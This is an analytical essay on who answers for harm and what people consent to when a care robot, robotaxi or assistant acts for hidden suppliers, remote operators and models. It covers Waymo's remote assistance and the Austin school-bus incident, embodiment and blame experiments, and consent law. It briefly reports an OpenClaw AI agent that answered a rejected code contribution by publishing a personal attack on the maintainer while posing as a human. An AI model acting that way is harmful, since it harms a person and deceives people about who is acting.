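# Who answers when a robot or AI assistant acts for a larger hidden system

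## What does it mean for a robot to front for a hidden system?

A robot fronts for a hidden system when a person deals with one machine, but software, companies and workers out of sight determine much of what it does. The *front* is the robot or assistant that the person deals with. The *hidden system* is everything that shapes the front's conduct but is not apparent to that person, such as planning software, a language model on a distant server, a worker watching through a camera, or a partner firm that fills an order. Assistants on a phone or a website can be fronts too, though a robot can also injure someone.

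People have long dealt with organisations through intermediaries. A hotel receptionist speaks for an owner whom the guest never meets, and the law of agency, which governs what one person does on another's behalf, developed around such cases. But a receptionist can tell the guest who employs her, and the guest can sue her personally. A robot can name its backers only if someone has set it up to do so, and nobody can sue it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI accountability based on published research and 27 expert interviews, lists this lack of legal personhood among the conditions that prevent sanctions. Anyone with a complaint about a robot therefore has to find out who behind it must answer for its conduct and who pays for the harm. Another question is what the person agreed to in the first place.

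More companies are now behind a single robot because the controlling software has become a component that one firm buys from another. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind models that run on other companies' robots, including Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and the two-armed Franka Duo. Developers can adapt one of these models to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer model for controlling movement, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026.

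### A care home and its suppliers

Suppose that a care home rents a robot with two arms, strong enough to help lift a resident. The home's name is on its chest, and the robot uses that name when it introduces itself. Five businesses stand behind it:

- The **care home** is the *deployer*, the business that puts the front before the public.
- A **maker** built the body.
- An **orchestration company** runs the *orchestrator*, the software that plans tasks and hands them to robots, models, services or people.
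- A **model laboratory** supplies the language model.
- A **contractor** provides *remote operators*, people who advise or steer the robot from elsewhere.

Although the example is invented, its parts are real. United Robotics Group offers robots for rent, including a humanoid that talks with residents, in *Service robots in care homes*. Fairfax Manor, a care home in the north of England, gave the name "Alfred" to a delivery robot from the Californian firm Bear Robotics, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *UK care home intros food delivery robot* (2024). In a German research project, care staff remotely steered a humanoid in private homes, according to Hannover Messe's *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (2025).

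### One request, from microphone to motor

A resident in bed asks the robot to fetch her blue blanket. Recognition software turns the sound from the robot's microphones into text and the images from its cameras into a description. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically happens next in a commercial robot. The system sends the text and the description to a large language model, along with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions written in advance that define the robot's role, its available skills, the format of its answers and its safety limits. The model often runs in the cloud because it needs more computing power than the robot carries. It returns a sentence for the robot to speak, a command from a fixed list of actions, or both, so "I'll get it for you" and the first step towards the door may come from the same server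 response. Under the system prompt, the model should return no action if the request is ambiguous or unsafe.

Fetching a blanket takes many steps, and the orchestrator keeps track of them. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one such model, which converses with people, plans a task and then passes the movement to other software. Developers give it a list of "tools" it can call on, such as a navigation program, a web search or any function they have written themselves. In one demonstration it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. Other designs divide the work further, as in *ABot-ER* (2026), where a reasoning model judges the scene and proposes a plan, while a separate program, the agent runtime, determines when to consult the model and supervises what follows. One company could supply the reasoning model for the care home's robot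 while another controls when the robot consults it.

The blanket has been at the laundry, so the orchestrator queries the laundry firm's stock system, a partner service, and gets back a shelf number in the linen room. There the robot finds two blue blankets folded together and cannot grip either. The orchestrator brings in a remote operator, who looks through the robot's camera and guides its arm. Little in the software has to change for this, because the orchestrator treats the human as one more tool. Hansen and Xu report tests in which the same orchestrating model sent instructions sometimes to an action model and sometimes to a human controlling the robot remotely.

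The robot moves without human help for the rest of the trip. A translation layer that the manufacturer defines matches each command to a skill such as walking or grasping. Smaller models and control programs work out the path and drive the motors. The sensors then register the changed surroundings, and the cycle starts again.

| Step | Who may be in charge | What the resident can notice |
|---|---|---|
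| Speech and sensors | The maker, or a speech-software firm | The robot turns towards her |
| Planning | The orchestration company | A pause |
| Language model | The model laboratory | A reply in the robot's usual voice |
| Partner service | The laundry firm | Nothing, unless the robot mentions it |
| Remote operator | The contractor | Nothing, since the robot is in another room |
| Movement | The maker, or the supplier of an action model | The robot returns with a blanket |

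The sequence of handovers is a *delegation chain*. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that later links lose the context of the original request, including its conditions and limits. For example, the operator choosing between two blue blankets never heard the resident say which one was hers.

The chain behind a robot can also be short. Parada describes a version of the laboratory's action model that runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection. The resident could not tell from her bed whether a robot was of this kind or had five companies behind it.

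### Body, mind and identity

Research on human-robot interaction has a vocabulary for this gap between what a robot is and how it appears. Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, in *You Had Me at Hello*, distinguish the *body*, which is the physical machine, from the *mind*, which is the software that controls it, and the *identity*, which is the persona it performs through its name, its voice and the way it refers to itself. Humans come with one of each, and people tend to expect the same of robots. Engineers are free to combine them differently. Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, studied several of the combinations, and the field now recognises four:

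- **One-for-one.** Each body has its own mind. Two care robots that share no software and no memory would be an example.
- **One-for-all.** One mind controls many bodies at once, as when a single orchestrator runs every robot in the home.
- **Re-embodiment.** One mind moves from body to body. *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) concerns a system in which a person begins a conversation with a robot and continues it with a device that the person wears.
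- **Co-embodiment.** Several minds share one body. A care assistant and a pharmacy's assistant might both speak through the same robot.

In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a variant they call split embodiment. Their robot had two personas, "Ping" in the head and wheeled base and "Pong" in the arm and gripper, each with its own voice and loudspeaker. The researchers wrote all the dialogue beforehand, and a hidden experimenter triggered some of the movements. The two characters existed only in how the robot was presented, but participants could still tell them apart.

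A robot's identity is a design choice and need not match the mind that controls it. Bejarano and colleagues note that a single controlling program can give each of its robots a different name and voice, so that users take them for separate individuals. The care home's robot has the opposite mismatch. Its orchestrator, its language model and at times a human operator all control one body, which makes it a case of co-embodiment in terms of control, but it has one name and one voice, so residents meet a single individual. The four terms fit this case awkwardly because they usually treat mind and identity as going together. Questions of responsibility require separating them, because the identity belongs to the care home, whose name it bears, while most of the mind belongs to companies the resident has never heard of.

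### Hidden from whom?

Bejarano and colleagues also point out that a user can observe only the robot's speech and movements, while a designer can see why the robot produced them as well, and which components several robots share. But in a chain of five companies, no one designs the whole system, and a boundary between two of its parts can be opaque in three ways.

The system may be *hidden from the user*. The resident does not know that the laundry firm or the contractor helped fetch her blanket, though the orchestration company does. Nguyen and colleagues describe an extreme case involving OpenClaw, an open-source *AI agent* (software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision). A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts on several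 sites under a persona that passed for human. For more than a week no one could identify the person running it, so people could see only the agent.

A boundary may also be *hidden from the deployer*. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a supply chain can add its own system prompt to a language model, and deployers are often unaware of what the others have added. The care home can read its own manager's instructions but may never see those the orchestration company placed ahead of them, though both shape what the robot tells residents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem with knowledge of risks, which suppliers keep to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

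Finally, the workings may be *unclear even to the operator*, the company that runs the system. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, and stay invisible until the product is in use. AI agents that start other agents make this worse because, in the view of Nguyen and colleagues, the chain can then grow faster than anyone can trace it.

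The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. Users can learn about the contractor from a notice or a spoken disclosure, and a contract can oblige the orchestration company to show the care home its prompts. Neither helps when nobody has the information. Researchers disagree about how serious that last case is. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, regard tracing a harm through components from many suppliers as a technical problem that further work can solve. Nguyen and colleagues hold that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries. Their evidence, mainly published papers and interviews, shows that many professionals find such systems untraceable, but not that the systems are untraceable. They also limit the claim to arrangements that stay as they are, and accept that changing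 the arrangement could restore accountability. On that reading, the two positions are fairly close and differ over how much would have to change.

### Accountability, liability and consent

*Accountability* means having to explain what happened and put it right. Most of the literature starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the care home, the forum might be a resident, her family, an inspector or a court. Explanation alone does little for someone who has suffered a loss, so *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) examines how the arrangements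 between companies help or block redress.

The standard obstacle to assigning responsibility is the "many hands" problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described for computer systems in 1996. When many people and firms contribute to a product, it may be hard to find out whose part failed. In a robot, the fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them. Modular supply chains also give companies an incentive to ignore problems outside their own part, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that they tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

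*Liability* means having to pay compensation. It often follows from accountability, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) rightly distinguishes the two. Under *strict liability*, which requires no proof of carelessness, a company can owe compensation even if nobody has established what went wrong. An insurer may settle a family's claim without giving them any explanation. A company may also give a full and honest account of an accident and legally owe nothing.

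According to Haklidir, *consent* authorises an action beforehand, whereas responsibility is assigned to someone afterwards. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it. These conditions were written for the processing of personal data and do not carry over neatly to a machine that lifts people out of bed. Consent also does not settle the other two questions. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation can still demand an explanation and compensation if the surgeon is careless.

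### Four events at the care home

Four events involving the care home's robot put these concepts to work:

- While the robot is helping a resident in her room, its camera feed goes to a remote operator.
- The robot promises a visitor that the home will waive a $400 fee.
- The robot orders a $2,000 mattress.
- The robot drops a resident, causing $80,000 of loss.

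## What are people told about the system behind a robot, and whom do they blame?

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a robot with people behind it. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles to ask about the workers who help the vehicles remotely. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, all replied. They explained how remote help works and who provides it, but none gave a figure that would show how much their vehicles depend on it.

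### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of these agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, though no agent watches a particular group of cars. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that meets something ambiguous sends a request to a queue, and the request goes to a free agent with the right training. The agent answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves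 the situation before the agent answers. It can also reject a suggestion. In one video Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo calls this advice, not control, and most of the other companies make the same distinction. The distinction matches a 2023 guideline from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, under which a remote assistant supplies information and the driving system alone decides how to act on it. Aurora says it led the work on those definitions. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the guideline. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but a car can still act on a remote assistant's wrong answer even when the programme meets the industry's definition of advice.

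*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies using their letters and later correspondence. The delays below are one-way signal travel times between vehicle and worker.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one the car proposes | Michigan | 100–140 |
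| Motional | Advise on the car's path | United States | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited advice in a set format | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

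Tesla is the exception on control, because its staff can take over a car and drive it slowly out of a bad position. They can do this when the car is stationary or barely moving, once they have tried everything else. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specialist team in the United States prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

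All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Markey had asked how often a vehicle calls for help and how often the answer changes its driving plan. Waymo objected that a raw count of requests is not very informative, since its cars resolve most of them alone, and it treats the detailed data as a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies measure these things differently and that the numbers could mislead. Both objections have some force against the first figure but are much weaker against the second, which would distinguish a car that occasionally checks a detail from one that cannot finish its trips without a person.

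Markey's other complaints are about Waymo's staff abroad, who hold Philippine driving licences and whose signals take longer to arrive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) names Buddy Carter, a congressman from the opposing Republican party, as another critic of the practice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was drafting a bill.

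### When a car takes bad advice

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 is a reason to doubt this. A preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended. It hit nobody. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which is illegal in Texas.

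The car acted correctly until it received the agent's answer. Waymo's safeguard works best for a suggested path, because the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect. A factual answer is harder to check if the car asked because it could not work out the answer itself. Waymo wrote in its letter that cars sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed, so the Austin car may have had better information than the agent. If so, it gave the agent's answer too much weight.

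In his report, Markey asks whether the agent in the Austin case held an American licence and whether a slow connection played a part. The NTSB had already placed the agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent's wrong answer is the only error documented in the report, so the report's complaint about overseas workers has no documented error to support it, though this does not show that staff in the Philippines are just as safe.

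Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the companies' distinction between "advice" and "control" and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He thinks the important question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe as a combination. "Driver" overstates the role of the agent in Austin, who never touched the steering. But Koopman's question fits the incident better than the companies' terms do, because those terms describe who moves the wheel, and this car moved because of a person's judgement.

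Remote staff also act for the car after a collision. According to the NTSB, a Waymo struck a student, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. A bystander would see an empty car pull over and could not tell who had arranged it.

Passengers could have found out about some of this. Waymo published an explanation of its remote assistance in 2024. Its use of staff in the Philippines came out at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, when Markey questioned the company's chief safety officer. Koopman quotes Waymo's statement, on a help page, that it does not operate any of its cars remotely. That is accurate if "operate" means "steer", but a passenger could reasonably take it to mean that nobody outside the car affects where it goes. Markey's report describes remote assistance as largely unknown to the public but offers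 no survey as evidence.

The companies also differ in what their workers can see or hear inside the car. Motional's staff have no access to interior cameras or microphones. Waymo's agents can check whether the cabin is occupied or dirty, which implies some view of the interior. Tesla's can speak with a passenger who asks for help, one of the few times a passenger hears from someone in the hidden system.

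### Robots and assistants at home

A remote worker looking into a home sees much more than one looking at a road. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and presented remote operation as part of the product. If the robot cannot yet do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it while looking through its cameras. The company said operators would connect only with the owner's approval, owners could put rooms off limits, and software could blur the people in view. Joanna Stern, who tried NEO for *The Wall Street Journal* before the launch, did not see it do anything autonomously.

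A NEO owner who has read the terms therefore knows more about the people behind the machine than most robotaxi passengers do. A visitor to the same house may know nothing about them, because the owner gives approval in their own app. This raises the question of whether the owner can consent on the visitor's behalf.

Even a robot's owner might not know that it is connected to an outside system. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, in *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), took apart the software of the Unitree G1, a humanoid from a Chinese maker, and watched its network traffic. They found that the robot sent data about its sensors and internal services to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the security problems that users had reported. Fixes that keep intruders out do not necessarily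 end a transmission that the maker itself set up, and an owner without the researchers' skills would struggle to check.

The finding concerns data leaving the robot, and does not show that anyone in China was steering it or watching live video. The system would be hidden from the care home as well as from its residents, so the manager could answer a family's questions honestly but incorrectly.

Software assistants have hidden suppliers too. Under an arrangement Apple announced in 2024, Siri could pass a difficult question to OpenAI's ChatGPT after asking the user's permission, so the user knew when an outside company was becoming involved. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini. A request handled by such a model can stay within Apple's devices and servers, so there is no visible handover at which to ask permission.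 Users have to learn about Google's role from the news, although its technology may have shaped every answer.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer, can also use email and messaging accounts that its user connects. The user knows that software is acting, and usually knows which company's model it runs on. Someone who receives an email from the agent sees a familiar name and address and may not suspect that software is involved.

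In all these cases people learn about the hidden system from a source outside the encounter, such as a company blog, an app setting or a security researcher's paper. Several experiments have tested what people conclude from the machine's name, voice and behaviour alone.

### One mind or three?

Bejarano and colleagues asked 166 people to imagine walking up to a help desk with three robots behind it. Each participant then watched seven of 42 animated storyboards in which the robots introduced themselves. The storyboards differed in who spoke, whether the robots said "I am" or "we are", how they referred to each other, and whether they shared a name and a voice. Participants described in their own words whom they could interact with, and rated how much the robots seemed to form a unit. The pictures did not show how many programs controlled the robots.

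People still drew conclusions about whether the robots shared one mind. Of 1,112 written answers, 586 showed signs that the writer thought one mind ran all the robots, and 542 showed signs that the writer thought each robot had its own. Some showed both, typically when one robot spoke for the other two. On a scale from 0 to 100, robots with a shared name and voice scored 80 for unity, compared with 54 for robots with separate names and voices. Robots that said only "we are" scored 87, and robots that said only "I am" scored 66.

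Names and voices also changed how people imagined the robots were related. When the robots had separate names and voices, 46% of the answers that described a relationship treated them as unconnected individuals. When the robots shared a name and voice, only 8% did, and 27% described them as literally one being. Bejarano and colleagues recommend ways for designers to create either impression, and they suggest that a robot could one day estimate how people perceive it and adjust its behaviour to encourage the preferred view.

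The answers contain little about the organisation behind the desk. Researchers classed only 14 as describing the robots as representatives of something larger and 30 as calling them its workers, though some of the 202 answers that called the robots a group were also about the help desk. The questions were about the robots, so this is weak evidence that people overlook the company, but it suggests that a robot's introduction makes people think about the robots themselves and seldom about an employer.

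The main result also calls for some caution. The participants watched cartoons of abstract robots, and each gave several of the 1,112 answers, so there were fewer than 1,112 independent judgements. The 42 storyboards covered only some of the several hundred possible combinations, so the researchers could not work out how the cues interact. Part of the effect of "we are" may come from the shared voice that often accompanied it. The differences are large enough that the general finding probably holds despite these problems, but the exact contribution of each cue is uncertain.

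### Trust in a body and trust in an identity

These impressions determine what people think there is to trust. In 2021, Tom Williams and colleagues proposed Deconstructed Trustee Theory, which holds that a person can trust a robot's body and its identity separately, and can trust one more than the other. Moore and colleagues report that Williams's experiment found such differences. For example, a care-home resident might trust a robot's arms to hold her weight but doubt that its persona will keep a secret. If a second robot greeted her with the same name and voice, her doubts about the persona could carry over to it, but she would have no experience of its arms.

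Bejarano and colleagues argue that the number of bodies and identities a person believes a system has determines where that person thinks trust can be placed. The theory does not account for a supplier that the person perceives as neither a body nor an identity. The contractor whose worker guides the arm has no body in the room and no name that the resident has heard, so the robot gains or loses trust in the contractor's place.

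A conversation between two robots could reveal part of the hidden system. *From One to Another* (Tan, Reig and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a large humanoid robot as a receptionist and a small wheeled robot as a guide. A visitor told the receptionist where she wanted to go and how fast she liked to walk, and the receptionist summoned the guide. In one group, the robots exchanged the details silently. In another, the receptionist mentioned that it had sent the information, and in a third, it recited the request aloud. Each group had 12 usable participants from the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 61. Everyone met the robots three times because the researchers also varied how politely the receptionist treated the guide.

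Silence lowered the receptionist's likability and the guide's perceived competence. The receptionist scored 4.55 out of 9 for likability when it was silent and 6.60 when it recited the request. People rated the guide's competence at 5.32 out of 7 after a silent handover, 6.28 after a recited one and 6.25 after a brief acknowledgement. Participants also seemed warier of the guide after a silent handover, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust in the guide did not differ significantly between the groups. It was already about 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, and all the participants had seen the guide succeed in a practice run.

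The researchers also asked the 36 participants what the second robot knew. Of these, 34 believed it knew their destination, but only 17 believed it knew their name. Several explained that a robot that could not speak had no reason to know their name. This reasoning is sensible for people, who tend to pass on what the next person needs, but software can just as easily pass on everything it has. What a machine appears to need is therefore a poor guide to what it has received. A resident who reasoned this way would assume the laundry firm knew only about her blanket.

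The robots in Tan and colleagues' experiment named a second machine, but both machines were in front of the visitor. The experiment did not test a robot that mentions a distant company or a human operator. People might well find such a mention less reassuring than a polite exchange between two robots, so a deployer has a commercial reason not to test it.

### Moving the blame within one robot

Moore and colleagues tested directly whether how a robot is presented affects blame. In the *split* version of their two-persona robot, Ping had the head and wheels and Pong had the arm. In the *shared* version, both personas spoke from the head and said "we" about the whole machine. A third group met Ping alone. Each group had 12 participants after the researchers excluded nine people because of robot faults or survey mistakes.

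The researchers planned the robot's failures, which were the same for every participant. In a sorting task, the robot and the participant worked separately, each putting blocks into a bin. The robot twice failed to grip one block and dropped another off the side of the table. In an arranging task, the two built a row of blocks together until the robot tried to push the blocks closer and swept them all off the table. Participants then said who was to blame.

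| Task and version | Pong only | Both personas | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, split control | 8 of 12 | Not given | Not given |
| Sorting, shared control | Not given | 8 of 12 | Not given |
| Arranging, split control | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | Ping 1 |
| Arranging, shared control | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | Ping 1, neither 1 |

All 12 people in the group that met one persona blamed Ping for both failures. The difference between split and shared control was statistically significant for sorting (p = 0.04) but not for arranging (p = 0.29). Moore and colleagues suspect that the arranging failure looked like a joint one because the robot had to turn its wheels as well as move its arm. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that 12 people per group are too few to detect any but a large effect. The difference was in the same direction for both tasks, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

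People's answers changed even though the machine was the same throughout. The split version needed only a $10 loudspeaker, some idle movements and different wording. Moore and colleagues suggest that a designer could give the tasks most likely to fail to a minor persona, so that people keep their trust in the main one. In the care home, the robot might use one voice for chatting and another for lifting, and a resident who had a bad experience being lifted might still confide in the first voice.

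The evidence that splitting control protects trust is weaker than the evidence that it shifts blame. Moore and colleagues predicted that Ping's ratings would hold up better under split control, but their main analysis did not support this. A pattern like this appeared only in a further analysis, which they present as preliminary, after they swapped the answers of four participants who seemed to have confused the two similar names. The single-persona group's ratings of competence and trust also did not drop after the same failures. If that holds, a company worried about its robot's reputation might do best with one persona, even though everyone blames it.

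The blame question was also limited because participants could choose only Ping, Pong, both or neither, and not the programmers, the university or the hidden experimenter. The researchers caused the failures, so "neither" was the most accurate answer available, but in the arranging task only one of the 24 people who had met two personas chose it. The experiment therefore shows how people divide blame among the characters in front of them, but not whether they would blame anyone behind those characters if the form allowed it.

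The participants were also unlike people who live in care homes. Their average age was about 23, the researchers recruited them on a university campus, and all of them rated their computer experience at the top of the scale. The worst thing that happened in the study was that a few blocks fell on the floor. Someone with a broken hip has a strong reason to ask who made the robot, while a frightened or confused resident may be unable to ask. We can't infer either reaction from how students assign fault for dropped blocks.

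### The moral crumple zone

Only Ping and Pong could be blamed, but most working robots have people nearby. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that these people tend to get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. Elish argues that a human operator in a complex automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The concept applies when the operator had only limited control over what happened, not when the operator alone caused the accident.

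Elish's evidence consists of case histories, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls or the automation had given them confusing information. Case histories can show that this happens but not how often, because an accident in which the manufacturer took the blame would be a poor illustration and might be left out.

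An experiment by Awad, Levine and colleagues, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), comes closer to testing Elish's claim. Participants read about crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This supports part of Elish's claim, because a human error seems to draw attention away from a machine's. It also limits the claim, because participants did not automatically blame the human when only the machine was at fault.

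The killing of Elaine Herzberg by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 follows the same pattern. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the car's software had failed to identify Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death. The case shows that an employee can take the criminal blame even when the company pays the settlement.

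Remote workers fit the theory less obviously, because they are nowhere near the accident. In Austin, no parent at the bus stop could have identified the agent in Michigan. The agent became prominent only when investigators reconstructed the exchange. Two days after the NTSB released its account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran a story titled *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The title is wrong, because the NTSB's account describes the agent's wrong answer but says that the information is preliminary and leaves the probable cause open.

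This one headline cannot establish how the public assigns blame, and the agent did make a mistake that mattered, but it shows how a remote worker far from the scene can become the person most closely tied to an incident in the records. Waymo's letter says that the company logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and Aurora links each session to the worker's user ID. An investigator can therefore trace a wrong answer to one person. Many people took part in the design process that led to asking a yes-or-no question and letting the car move after a single reply, but no comparable log of those decisions is public.

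Company procedures can strengthen or weaken the effect. Waymo says that it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent handles live requests again. That may be a sensible precaution, but it treats the error as the worker's. Aurora says that it investigates why a worker made an error and may change its tools or processes as a result, which allows for the possibility that the worker was shown a bad question.

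At the care home, the robot drops a resident while a care assistant is standing beside the bed. Moore's single-persona group suggests the family would blame the robot, which has one name and one voice. Elish's account suggests they would blame the care assistant, who could perhaps have stepped in, or the remote operator if one was connected. None of the experiments described here asked people to choose between a robot, a carer, an unseen operator and several companies, so it is hard to say which expectation is better.

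None of them measured legal responsibility either. A court would ask who owed the resident a duty, whether someone broke it, and whether a product was defective, and it could find against a company the family had never thought to blame. First impressions still affect what reaches the court. A family that blames the care assistant may complain to the home, be satisfied when it dismisses her, and never ask the orchestration company for its logs.

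## What has a person consented to when other systems act behind the robot?

A care home's robot is helping a resident out of bed when its software fails to locate her left arm. It sends its camera feed to a remote operator, who guides the lift. The resident had agreed to let the robot help her, and one page of the contract she signed when she moved in mentions cameras. Neither agreement shows that she consented to a stranger watching her in her nightdress.

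Permission to touch someone, permission to use her data and assent to a contract are separate in law, and each has its own test.

### Touch, data and contracts

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, brought legal categories of consent into research on human-robot interaction. They start from the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs that entitle the victim to compensation. One example is battery, meaning harmful or unwanted contact. Consent can turn what would otherwise be battery into ordinary help. The best form is *actual consent*, the person's own willingness, whether she says so or just holds out an arm. It counts only if she has the mental capacity to decide and nobody has forced her. She can attach conditions and change her mind.

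The law also makes allowances for people who act without actual consent:

- **Apparent consent.** They reasonably believe that the person agrees, although she does not. A nurse may take the blood pressure of a patient who silently hates being touched.
- **Presumed consent.** They know that she has not agreed but reasonably believe that she would if asked, as when a passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car.
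- **Constructive consent.** A minor, socially justified act is lawful even over her objection. A police officer can make a driver wait at the scene of an accident.

Sarathy and colleagues add *reluctant consent*, where someone goes along with an act unwillingly. A court may accept this as consent, but they think a robot should notice the reluctance and look for an alternative.

When the resident holds out her arm, the home can reasonably infer that she agrees to a lift, but not to an observer whom nobody has mentioned. Any conditions she has set also limit her consent. If she has told the home that only women may help her wash, her consent does not cover help from a robot whose arm is steered by a man at the contractor's office.

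Sarathy and colleagues note that contract law looks at a person's outward conduct more than their private wishes, so a resident who signs the home's agreement without reading it is normally bound by it.

The GDPR is stricter about consent to the use of data. The person must agree through a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The request must be distinct from other terms, so a signature on a general contract is not enough. The person must also be able to refuse without being made worse off.

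| | Touch | Use of data (GDPR) | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it valid | Willingness, capacity, no coercion | A free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice | Outward signs of agreement |
| Can she withdraw? | At any time | At any time | Only as the terms or the law allow |
| Is signing the home's contract enough? | No, she can refuse on the day | No, the request must be separate | Usually |

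### Why information may not be enough

One way to address the problem of the hidden operator is to tell the resident about him. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that this is enough for social robots. Medicine and research have a special standard of informed consent because laypeople cannot work out the risks unaided, and that standard requires people to be informed and to understand what they are told. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that she will lose a whole organ.

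Berzuk and colleagues name two things that a robot's design can damage. One is *congruence*, the match between what a robot appears to be and what it can do, and between what the user believes about the robot and what is true. For example, a robot may close its eyes while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording. The philosopher John Danaher thinks hiding an ability is worse than faking one, because it leads people to lower their guard. A care robot that turned its head away while a resident undressed, but kept streaming video, would clearly be hiding an ability.

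The other is *autonomy*, the freedom to decide. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue dull tasks when they tried to stop. Nearly half obeyed, even though they had been told beforehand that they could stop whenever they liked. Some explained that they did not expect the robot to handle an unusual reply.

That was a short, staged task, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* is a legal and ethical analysis, mostly from a Canadian perspective, with no experiment of its own. The main problem it raises is people's instinctive reactions to lifelike machines, which no notice can prevent. A remote operator is easier to explain, because most adults can understand "a person at another company can see you now" and act on it. For a care home resident, the bigger difficulty is being free to refuse, since knowing about the camera gives her no choice if the alternative is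 to stay in bed. Berzuk and colleagues point out that courts rarely interfere with take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

### How consent weakens along a chain

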